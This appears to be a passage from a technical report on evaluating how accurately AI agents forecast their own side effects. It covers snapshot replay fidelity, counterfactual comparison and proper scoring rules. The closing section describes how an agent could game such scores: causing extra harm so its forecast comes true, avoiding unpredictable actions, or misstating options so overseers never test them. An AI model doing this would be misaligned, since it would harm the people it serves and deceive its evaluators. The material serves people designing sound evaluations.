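Aligning the random numbers does not help if the environment magnifies small differences. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a vaccine that only protects people can sometimes increase the spread of a disease through chaos-like mechanisms. Misaligned random numbers only make such increases appear more common than they are.

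An agent opening a page in a busy shop could similarly delay another request by a few milliseconds, and that delay could determine which of two customers gets the last lamp in stock. The other customer then buys from someone else, the warehouse reorders on a different day, and every later record has a different number. By morning the state difference has thousands of lines. Cancelling a hundred orders might produce about as many, so the length no longer indicates whether the agent did anything important. The agent also could not have listed these changes in advance, however well it knew the shop.

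Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, faced this problem when they tried to define an AI system that changes little, because chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify even its smallest effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Alice wins instead of Bob, partly because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should not count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close.

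Their proposal is to compare what one could predict beforehand. Choose a large set of variables that describe the world, and write V for one combination of their values. X means that somebody switched the AI on, and ¬X means that nobody did. One version of their measure is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. If nobody can predict the voter, Alice's chance of winning is 50% whether or not the AI makes breakfast, and R is zero. If the AI can predict the voter and serves apricots in order to elect Alice, her chance rises to nearly 100% and R to nearly 0.5. The measure ignores accidents and detects steering.

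Lindner and colleagues restate the idea for reinforcement learning. They compare p(s | A), the probability of each state given the agent's actions, with p(s | B), its probability given the baseline's actions. Both probabilities average over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. Any measure of the distance between two distributions could then serve as the penalty. They compare distributions because a single no-action run is one path through a chaotic environment, and an agent penalized for every departure from it will learn to do nothing. In 2021 they knew of no method that had implemented the idea, although SafeLife's averaging over 1,000 successive states comes close.

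A tester can estimate such probabilities by rerunning both arms while varying whatever the agent doesn't control, such as the random seed and the exact arrival times of customers. If the tester instead restored the same morning with the same draws every time, the apricots would lead to Alice's election in every run, and a coincidence would look like a reliable effect.

Comparing runs on a few broad outcomes, such as how many lamps the shop sold, avoids two problems that arise when there are many possible end states. The first is that R can be small even when the agent has a large effect. Suppose the night can end in any of 1,000 equally likely states with the agent, and in any of 1,000 entirely different ones without it. No single state's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001. The second problem is that the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute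 differences and would be 1 here, is hard to estimate with so many states. Two batches of ten no-action runs would probably have no end state in common, and would look as different from each other as from the agent's runs.

Comparing probabilities also leaves out what happened to particular people. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, criticises the reading on which a butterfly's flapping changes the probability of a distant storm. The butterfly effect is about which events actually occur and what they depend on. A customer who lost the last lamp lost it because the agent opened a page, even if both customers had a 50% chance of getting it with or without the agent. With those probabilities, the agent could change who gets the lamp on anywhere from 0% to 100% of nights. This omission is harmless when deciding whether to let the agent work tomorrow,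 since nobody can act on an effect that nobody can predict, but somebody investigating last night's complaint might well want to know whether the agent changed who got the lamp.

### Identical snapshots that lead to different nights

So far the restored shop has been a true copy of the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, reports an experiment in which restored copies matched the saved snapshot byte for byte but then behaved differently from the original. They used a test environment whose tools could be made to fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a language model. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, let the original run continue, and compared it with runs from restored copies. They confirmed each match with a cryptographic fingerprint, and each restored program started with the same random seed as the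 original.

| Runs compared | States with a difference, of 24, at a 5% tool-failure rate | At a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after also restoring the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The original program had already used some of its random numbers by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how many. Each restored copy therefore began again at the start of the sequence, and its tools failed at different moments from the original's. The mismatches were about as frequent as two unrelated sequences would have produced. Comparing the copies with the run that had continued without a restore revealed the fault. Comparing them only with each other could not have revealed it, because all five made the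 same mistake and agreed perfectly.

For an average effect, the wrong position in a random stream need not matter, because it only changes which random draws a run gets. But the five agreeing copies are one result repeated five times. A tester who treated them as five independent runs would report a standard error of zero, so each rerun used to estimate an average needs a fresh seed.

A fidelity check has to compare the outcome the agent is estimating. The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded, so anyone who checked only the grade would have reported perfect fidelity. Checking the grade is enough if the agent is estimating whether the task gets done, but not if it is estimating how many calls fail along the way.

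### Forty-two, sixty-eight or seventy

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the verdict on a replay depends on what one compares. They took all 71 failed runs from an old collection of AppWorld results and reran the recorded code twice under each of two policies. The first policy used the declared settings and fixed the random seed once at the start. The second also reset the seed to the same value before every step. In the strictest test, a replay had to match the original's printed output, its changes to 12 databases, and its grade and test counts.

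| What had to match | Reproduced under the declared settings, of 71 | With reseeding before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and grade | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and grade | 66 | 70 |
| Grade only | 70 | 70 |

Reseeding appears to fix 26 runs in the first row but only 4 in the second. Most of the difference came from login tokens, the strings that prove a user has signed in. Their expiry times are partly random, so the printed output no longer matched when it included a token. Of the 25 runs that stopped for this reason, 24 reached the same databases and grade once the remaining code had run, and the other did not finish within the time limit. The four runs that differed in the second row had real differences in the phone app's records, including password-reset codes.

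The weaker test is reasonable for recorded code, which keeps running regardless of what the screen shows. A live agent reads the output and may react to it, which Liu and Lu did not test.

The reseeding policy reproduced more runs, but it also changed how the environment worked. One run logged in 20 times and received 20 different tokens under the declared settings. Under reseeding, each login drew the same random number, so the run received the same token every time. Both replays passed even the strictest test. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. Under the declared settings, the program could still use the first token to add an entry to a playlist. Under reseeding, the first token was also the latest, so logging out had cancelled it and the environment refused the request.

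Buffalo and colleagues warn against this kind of reuse. If a simulation labels its daily infection draws by person but not by day, each person gets the same draw every day, and events that should be independent become linked. A tester who reseeds before each step to keep two arms aligned could create a difference between them that neither the agent nor chance would have produced.

The measurement process can itself affect the result. AppWorld's grader changes which copy of some databases the export tool reads. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after grading, only 35 runs would have passed the strict test under the declared settings, and only 58 with reseeding. They therefore recorded the state before running the grader, which is a sensible rule for any test of impact.

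### Restoring files without the programs that use them

If a tester restores the files but not the memory of running programs, traces of the agent's run can carry over into the no-action run. Suppose the shop's order server keeps recently viewed orders in memory so it can respond faster. The agent cancels order 17, and the tester puts back the old database file without restarting the server. The file now lists order 17 as open, but the server's memory still lists it as cancelled. When the nightly job requests unpaid orders, the server responds using the order's status from the agent's run.

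Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a fault of this kind in AppWorld. The program kept its databases open in memory, so it ignored the files they restored and raised no error. Only their check on the restored data caught it. After they cleared the stored connections, all 25 restored copies behaved identically.

Restoring memory without files causes the reverse problem, since programs resume with expectations about files that have since changed. *DeltaBox* compares common methods for saving a sandbox:

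| Method | Files | Running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the programming tasks its developers studied, one step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files on average. DeltaBox saves the memory and files together, between two of the agent's actions, so that both are from the same moment. When restoring, it puts back the files before it lets the programs resume. Its speed matters most for training and search, which restore constantly, and less for a tester running a few dozen nights, who can wait a second for each.

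No sandbox snapshot covers everything. DeltaBox deliberately keeps connections to the language model outside the saved program, and a payment service on another company's computers will keep its records of the agent's run whatever the tester restores. The tester also needs to account for the clock, because two nightly jobs may appear overdue on a server restored on Wednesday from Monday's snapshot.

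The alternative to restoring a snapshot is to start afresh and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point. This reproduced the right state, including the random stream, in all 24 of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's cases. It is less dependable for agents that click on a screen. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, warn that slow loading, animations and timing can make the repeated actions drift from the original run. In their two environments, repeating ten steps took 15.7 and 11.3 seconds, while restoring a snapshot took about 3.

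### What an evaluator should publish

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that studies of agents publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an uninterrupted run. They found no earlier study of agent failures that reported one. What the certificate must show depends on whether the evaluator is measuring an average effect or the difference between two particular runs.

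| Item to publish | For an average effect | For a single paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with uninterrupted runs | The same distribution of outcomes, within a margin fixed in advance | The same outcome every time, given the same actions and draws |
| What the snapshot restores | Everything that affects the probabilities | All of that, plus the position of every random stream |
| Random draws | Fresh for each repetition, and shared between arms only to save runs | Shared between arms, with the rule for matching events |
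| Repetitions | Enough for the stated standard error | One pair for each set of draws, plus repeats to confirm that each arm is reproducible |

In both cases the evaluator should state which records the check compared and when, and show that the check can detect a fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in saved states and caught all 45 changes, though by design this couldn't reveal anything the snapshot had left out. The evaluator should also count restores that failed or never finished. Liu and Lu kept their unfinished run in the table as unknown instead of replacing it with an easier one. A perfect score on a small sample is limited evidence. If the 24 states had been a random sample, which they were not, finding no mismatches would still have been compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 14%.

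It may be impossible to reproduce an agent's outputs exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a commercially hosted model the same request with the same seed, none of four comparable pairs of answers matched, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. But comparing a run with one where the agent does nothing doesn't require the agent to repeat itself. The tester can keep the run that actually happened, restore the starting state with its random streams, and simulate the same night without the agent. To check that the shop was restored correctly, the tester can replay the agent's recorded commands without consulting the model again. If the simulated customers also run on a hosted model, the tester can't reproduce their random choices, and should score the agent on average effects rather than on single nights.

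## How an estimate of impact should be scored

The fourth premise is that an agent should get its best expected score by reporting its true estimate. Some scoring rules that look sensible don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that cancelling order 17 will also cancel the linked order. The tester counts a cancellation as 1 and no cancellation as 0, and deducts the gap between that number and the agent's stated probability. If the agent reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 1, its expected loss is only 0.3, so it gets a better expected score by claiming to be certain.

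### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the score a forecaster expects if it believes Q and states P, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. This assumes that the agent can't change the outcome to suit its forecast.

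Two strictly proper rules are common for yes-or-no outcomes. Let f be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Written as losses, so that lower is better, they are:

- the squared-error or Brier score, (f − y)²
- the logarithmic score, −log f if the event happens and −log(1 − f) if it doesn't.

If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) write it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The first term is zero only when f = p. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecast can reduce it. The agent in the example can now expect to lose 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.30 by saying 1.

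The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that an agent calls impossible. If such an event happens, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. Gneiting and Raftery relate this difference to the probability thresholds at which people act on forecasts. For example, a shopkeeper might block any action with more than a 5% chance of losing an order. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score therefore suits rare, serious harms, but the tester should decide in advance how to treat a stated probability of exactly zero, for example by counting it as 0.1%.

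### Scoring numbers

An estimate of how many orders the agent will cancel is a number, not a probability. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it will cancel one order and a 40% chance that it will cancel a linked group of six. The mean is 3 and the median is 1. The best answer is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*), so the tester has to tell the agent which error measure applies. Squared error suits the average effect because that effect is a difference between two means. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a family of rules, one for each strictly convex function, under which the mean is the best answer. Squared error is the simplest of these.

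A shopkeeper who is told "three" might like to know that three is impossible. The agent can instead state the whole distribution, and the tester can use the energy score. Written as a loss, its most common version is

E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where x is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the agent's stated distribution, and ‖ ‖ is distance. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for admitted uncertainty, so that an agent gains nothing by hiding it. If the agent states its 60% and 40%, it loses 0.8 if one order is cancelled and 1.8 if six are, which is 1.2 on average. Saying "one" for certain would cost it 2.0 on average.

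For a single number, this is the continuous ranked probability score. When an agent gives one figure instead of a distribution, the score is the absolute error, so a tester can compare the two kinds of agent. For vectors, such as the number of cancelled orders together with the number of emails sent, the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. A component measured in small units, such as revenue in pence, would dominate the others, so the tester should choose the scales beforehand.

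### The average effect under any pairing

The difference between two particular runs depends on how the tester pairs them, but the best estimate under squared error doesn't. If an agent states an impact of d and the average effect is τ, its expected squared error is

E(Y1 − Y0 − d)² = (τ − d)² + Var(Y1 − Y0).

The pairing changes only the variance, which is the same for every forecast. In the earlier example, a customer orders on 60% of nights with the agent's email and 50% without it, so τ is 0.1.

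| How the runs are paired | Expected loss for saying 0.1 | Expected loss for saying 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The email never loses an order | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| The email changes the outcome on 90% of nights | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The truthful answer's loss is 0.01 lower in every row. Two testers who pair runs differently will report different losses but agree on which agent did better.

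Testers who pair runs differently may disagree if they ask for the whole distribution of differences. An agent that assumes the first row should give a 10% chance that the email gains an order and a 90% chance that it makes no difference. An agent that assumes the second row should give 30% for a gain, 20% for a loss and 50% for no difference. Both agents know the shop equally well, but their Brier scores, summed over the three possibilities, depend on the pairing. If the tester pairs runs as in the first row, the first agent loses 0.18 on average and the second 0.42. If the tester pairs them as in the second row, the first agent loses 0.86 and the second 0.62.

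More runs can't show which agent is right, because the pairing doesn't change either percentage. A tester who wants a distribution should either state the pairing in the question or ask for a separate distribution for each arm, which needs no pairing.

### A worked score

Suppose the agent's task is to remind a customer to pay for order 31, and the outcome is whether the customer has paid by eight the next morning. The agent puts the probability of payment at 0.9 if it sends the reminder and 0.2 if nobody does, so it forecasts an impact of 0.7. The tester runs the action and no-action arms twenty times each. The customer pays in 16 of the action runs (0.8) and 8 of the no-action runs (0.4), so the measured impact is 0.4.

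The squared error is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. This is too harsh on average, because the measured impact contains chance error of its own. Even an agent that knew the true impact exactly would usually miss the measured one. For a single proportion, Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased correction, which is to subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the measured proportion and n is the number of runs. When the two arms are independent, their corrections add up:

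0.8 × 0.2/19 + 0.4 × 0.6/19 = 0.021.

The corrected error is 0.09 − 0.021 = 0.069. If the arms share random draws, the tester should instead subtract the variance of the paired differences divided by the number of pairs.

An error of 0.069 means little without something to compare it with. The simplest reference is a forecast of no impact, which has a squared error of 0.16 and a corrected error of 0.139. The agent's skill is the share of the reference's error that it avoids:

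skill = 1 − 0.069/0.139 = 0.50.

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast of no impact has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than that has a negative skill. Without the correction, the agent's skill would have been 0.44.

The correction is the same for every forecast of the same runs, so it doesn't change how those forecasts rank. It matters when testers compare results based on different numbers of runs, or calculate skill. A corrected error can also be negative. For example, an agent that forecast exactly 0.4 would get −0.021. The tester should keep negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

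One such score is weak evidence about an agent because the measured impact has a standard error of about 0.15. The true impact could easily be 0.25 or 0.55, which would make the agent's true squared error 0.20 or 0.02, respectively. Averaging over many starting states reduces this uncertainty, and the correction keeps the average unbiased even with only two runs per arm.

The tester should also average the errors before calculating skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For example, suppose an agent thinks the impact is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so its honest estimate is 0.5. If the tester calculates skill for each case separately, an error counts sixteen times as much when the true impact is 0.2, because the reference's error is smaller there. The agent would then score best by reporting about 0.24. Averaging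 skill case by case rewards agents for understating their impact. Dividing the agent's total error by the reference's total error over many independent cases makes this incentive negligible.

An estimate of zero impact is also too easy to beat as a reference if the agent nearly always makes a difference. The average effect of reminders in other copies of the shop might be a better reference. An agent whose estimate is more accurate than that average must know something about this particular customer.

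An approver may care less about the size of an error than about whether it leads to a bad decision. Cheng and colleagues describe a measure called policy risk, which is 1 minus the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, of acting only where the estimates favour it. Estimating 0.7 instead of 0.4 would not change the agent's score on this measure, since both figures favour sending the reminder. The error would matter if a reminder were worth sending only when its effect was large.

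### Mistakes in the record

More runs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct errors in how the tester records outcomes. Suppose the checking program records 5% of unpaid orders as paid and 10% of paid orders as unpaid. Measured differences shrink to 85% of their true size, so a true impact of 0.40 appears as 0.34. An agent that correctly says 0.40 will score worse than one that says 0.34. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the general problem that proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth when the observations contain errors. When an agent states a whole distribution, such errors generally favour a more spread-out one, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024).

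Ferro constructs corrected scores that equal, on average, the scores the forecasts would have received against the truth. For the impact in this example, the tester can divide the measured difference by 0.85 if the error rates are known and the same in both arms. The recording errors must also be unrelated to the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, could not assume this and used a different correction, which is unbiased but no longer proper. A tester who uses a language model to judge outcomes can avoid this problem by not showing it the agent's estimate.

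### Right difference, wrong arms

Suppose a second agent says that the customer will pay with probability 0.5 after a reminder and 0.1 without one. Both probabilities are too low by 0.3, so the errors cancel and its impact estimate of 0.4 is correct.

| Corrected squared error | First agent (0.9 and 0.2) | Second agent (0.5 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| With the reminder | 0.002 | 0.082 |
| Without it | 0.027 | 0.077 |
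| Impact | 0.069 | −0.021 |

The second agent estimates impact more accurately than the first, although its estimates for both arms are much worse. Its errors have the same sign, so they cancel when one arm is subtracted from the other, while the first agent's errors have opposite signs and add up. A shopkeeper who needs the money by morning would still be better served by the first agent, which is nearly right about the chance of getting it. The second agent's accuracy on impact may also be a coincidence. If it underestimates how often customers pay, it could easily misjudge the impact on a customer who nearly always pays anyway.

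A model can also predict individual outcomes almost as well as a regression but estimate average effects much less accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models from 2024 and 2025 predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries responded in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models missed individual responses by 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than two ordinary regressions, which missed by 23.0 and 23.7. But the models missed the average effects of the experiment's messages by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

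When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar respondents, errors in individual responses fell to their lowest level for all three models, but errors in the average effects rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. A tester who chose a prompt using only the untreated group would have picked this one. Testers should therefore score each arm and the difference between them. The logarithmic score works only for the arms, because an impact is not a probability.

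### Lists of changes

An agent can also list the changes it causes, and the tester can compare its list with the changes found by comparing the two arms. Precision is the share of listed changes that the agent really caused. Recall is the share of caused changes that it listed. If a is the number of correct entries, b the number of wrong entries and c the number of omissions, then

precision = a/(a + b), recall = a/(a + c), and F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c),

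where F1 combines the two.

In the original shop example, the agent caused two cancellations and the nightly job made seven others. An agent might claim all nine, or mention only order 17.

| The agent's report | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cancellations | 0.22 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Order 17 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Order 17 and the linked order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

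F1 scores the agent that overlooked the linked order well above the one that claimed too much. A shopkeeper might prefer the second agent's longer list because it includes the damage. F2, which counts an omission four times as heavily as a wrong entry, reverses the ranking. The tester has to choose the weights before seeing the lists, and should publish precision and recall separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

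A scorer also has to decide whether to count the change the agent was told to make. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), which tests predictions of what business software will do after an action, removes from both lists the fields that the action wrote. Otherwise, a model would lose marks for not repeating its own input, and Gemma-4-31B's recall would have been about 48 points lower. In the shop, removing order 17 leaves only the linked order. The agent that mentioned only order 17 then has a recall of zero, which is a fair measure of what it knew about side effects.

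### When "nothing else changes" is nearly always right

The shop has 1,000 orders. An agent that says only order 17 will change is wrong only about the linked order, so its accuracy would be 99.9%, even though it missed the one change the shopkeeper needed to know about.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, recount that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 predictions of whether tornadoes would occur, and 96.6% were correct. Critics soon noticed that he would have been correct 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. Yet Finley did have skill, since 28 of his 100 tornado warnings were correct, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

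Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce skill score, which is the share of events that the forecaster predicted minus the share of non-events for which it gave a false alarm. Finley's tornado forecasts score 28/51 − 72/2752 = 0.52, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Computing the score requires counting the cases where nothing happened and nothing was predicted. This count is clear when the question is whether a task will have any side effect, but for a list of changes it is almost arbitrary, because it depends on how many fields the database has. Ebert and Milne accept F1 only where the count is unknown or not well defined, so F1 is reasonable for lists.

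When side effects are rare, the Peirce score rewards warning even when one is unlikely. If 2% of tasks have a side effect, the score penalises an omission 49 times as heavily as a false alarm, so an agent does best by warning whenever it thinks the chance is above 2%. That threshold depends on the mix of tasks in the test, not on what a shopkeeper would want. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) criticises such scores for this reason and fixes the threshold in advance. For example, if the shopkeeper wants a warning whenever the chance exceeds 10%, the tester can set a penalty of 1 point for a false alarm and 9 for an omission. An agent then minimises its expected penalty by warning whenever it thinks the chance is above 10%.

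Asking for probabilities avoids having to choose a single threshold, but the scores still need to be compared with a reference forecast. If side effects occur in 2% of tasks, an agent that always forecasts 0% has an average Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent. An agent that always forecasts 2% gets 0.0196. A tester should report how much better an agent does than the constant 2% forecast, which requires no knowledge of the individual task.

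### Giving more weight to serious harm

A deleted customer record should count for more than a wrong timestamp, but multiplying the score by the severity of what happened makes a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will delete a customer record, and the tester multiplies its Brier score by nine if it deletes one. The agent then gets its best expected score by reporting 50% instead of 10%.

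Scoring only the cases where harm occurred can favour forecasters who exaggerate, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who used the same information but always predicted 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. In the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist looked better. Judging agents only by published accidents would similarly favour agents that always predict disaster.

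The tester can avoid this problem by weighting the question instead of the outcome. "Will a customer record be deleted?" can count ten times as much as "Will a timestamp be wrong?", whatever the answers turn out to be. A sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is still proper. For amounts, Lerch and colleagues describe a version of the continuous ranked probability score that gives extra weight to chosen thresholds, such as losing more than 50 orders. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes a similar method for single-figure estimates.

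The categories also need careful definition, because a risk split across several of them can fall below the warning threshold in each. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) compares two forecasts in a system that issues a warning if any category has a probability of at least 10%. The first gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each, and the second gives moderate rain 11% and the others 0%. Only the second leads to a warning, although the first implies a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse. The paper therefore defines each category as "this bad or worse". For an agent, the categories could be any unrequested change, any unrequested change that staff can't reverse, and the permanent loss of a customer's records.

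Even with good weights, poor forecasts of rare harms can have little effect on a total that includes thousands of easy forecasts, so the tester should publish a separate score for each serious kind of harm. If a harm occurs in 1% of starting states, a hundred states will contain about one example. The tester can include more states where the harm is possible, as long as they choose the states before seeing the outcomes and keep some where the harm doesn't happen.

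### Vague answers and the level of detail

An estimate such as "This may affect some related orders" can't be scored, because almost no outcome would prove it wrong. Taggart and Wilke observe the same problem in weather warnings whose categories are described only in words. In their example, "unlikely" means below 10%, "possible" from 10% to 40%, "likely" from 40% to 70%, and "very likely" 70% or more. A tester can give an agent such a list or ask it for numbers.

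The tester shouldn't leave out questions an agent declines to answer, because the agent could then raise its average by skipping the hard ones. Giving the agent the reference forecast's score on those questions removes this advantage. If an agent gives a range, such as one to ten cancellations, the tester can use Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, which accounts for both the range's width and whether it contains the answer.

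A list of changes can also be vague, depending on how much of each change the agent has to name. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery* compares all its methods by table, field and new value, because one of them does not name the record that changed. Under this comparison, both cancellations in the shop would become the same entry, "orders, status, cancelled". An agent could get full marks without knowing that a second order was involved, so a test of impact should also require the record.

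Requiring too much detail causes the opposite problem. In an example from *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to predict the results of software calls, one call changes five fields. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but predicted a timestamp that was 34 seconds late. The benchmark required an exact match, so both failed, although no model could have known when the program would run. A tester should ignore such fields or allow a margin of error.

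All-or-nothing scoring hides large differences in ordinary fields as well. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict changes to the cells of a grid. In one setting, Kimi K2.5 predicted 33 of 192 final grids exactly and MiniMax M2.5 predicted 31. Yet among the 131 grids for which both gave a valid answer, Kimi typically had 4 wrong cells and MiniMax 39. Counting correct cells reveals this difference, but it also gives models credit for cells that never changed, and every model was less accurate on the cells that did. It is best to report accuracy on changed and unchanged cells separately.

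### Calibration and sharpness

An agent is calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have a side effect. Twelve of these are among 20 tasks that involve linked orders, and the other eight are among the remaining 80 tasks. Three agents state the following probabilities of a side effect:

| Agent | Tasks with linked orders | Other tasks | Average Brier score |
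|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0.120 |
| C | 90% | 0% | 0.146 |

Agents A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anybody decide which tasks to check. B's are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery say the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. C is overconfident, but it scores better than A because it can tell the two kinds of task apart. A shopkeeper who has seen C's record can learn to read its "90%" as 60%, but no such adjustment would make A's answers useful.

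The Brier score can be split into parts that show this:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the actual frequencies differ between groups of forecasts, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. For C, reliability is 0.026, resolution is 0.040 and uncertainty is 0.160. With few forecasts in each group, chance makes even a calibrated agent look unreliable. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives margins of error for each part, with and without a correction for this bias, and finds that the corrected figures vary more.

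To check the calibration of impact estimates, the tester can group cases by the agent's estimate. If the measured impact averages 0.4 across cases where the agent estimated about 0.7, the agent tends to overstate its impact. Grouping by measured impact instead would be misleading, because the cases with the largest measured impacts include many where chance exaggerated the effect. Even an agent that knew every true impact would seem to underestimate its impact in those cases.

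## When the agent can make its own estimate come true

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It holds for a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, but fails for an agent that forecasts its own impact, because the agent is about to cause that impact.

This gives the agent three ways to improve its score without knowing more about the shop. It can forecast a cancellation count and then act to reach it. It can choose actions whose effects are easy to predict, including doing nothing. Or it can misstate what would happen under an option, so that the shopkeeper never tries that option and never finds out.

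### Acting to match the forecast

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that order 17 is linked to another order, so cancelling it will cause either one or two cancellations. Its honest forecast is 1.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If it forecasts two and then cancels an extra order whenever there is no link, its error is always zero. Comparing the two arms will show an impact of two, because the agent did cause two cancellations. The measurement and the estimate are both correct, but half the time the shop loses an order for no reason.

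Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same danger in prediction markets, which pay people for accurate forecasts. If a company runs a market on whether a product will be released successfully, its staff may be able to profit by predicting failure and then sabotaging the release. Shi et al. characterise the proper scoring rules that create no such incentive, and find that removing the incentive can require overpaying when there are several forecasters.

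Matching a forecast can also be useful. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues consider volunteers who say when they will photograph a place. The organiser wants them to come when they said they would, and a strictly proper scoring rule encourages this. A shopkeeper might similarly like an agent that does what it said it would. The harm comes from actions the agent takes only to make its forecast correct.

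The agent may have only partial influence over the outcome. In one of the models in Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, an event would have probability p without a forecast, and a forecast of f changes this to

αf + (1 − α)p,

where α is the strength of the influence. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.2, a forecast of 0.7 is honest, because the probability stays at 0.7. Its expected Brier score is 0.210. But a forecast of 0.77 raises the probability to 0.71 and has a slightly better expected score, 0.207. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because the forecast makes the event more predictable. Chan proves that in this model every strictly proper rule rewards some misstatement, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. If α is 1, which means that the agent fully controls the outcome, it can get a perfect score by forecasting 0% or 100%.

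*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) allows the forecast to affect the outcome in any way. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after the forecaster has made it, and there may be several fixed points. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), so a forecaster choosing among these honest forecasts by score would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though the choice changes how likely a run is.

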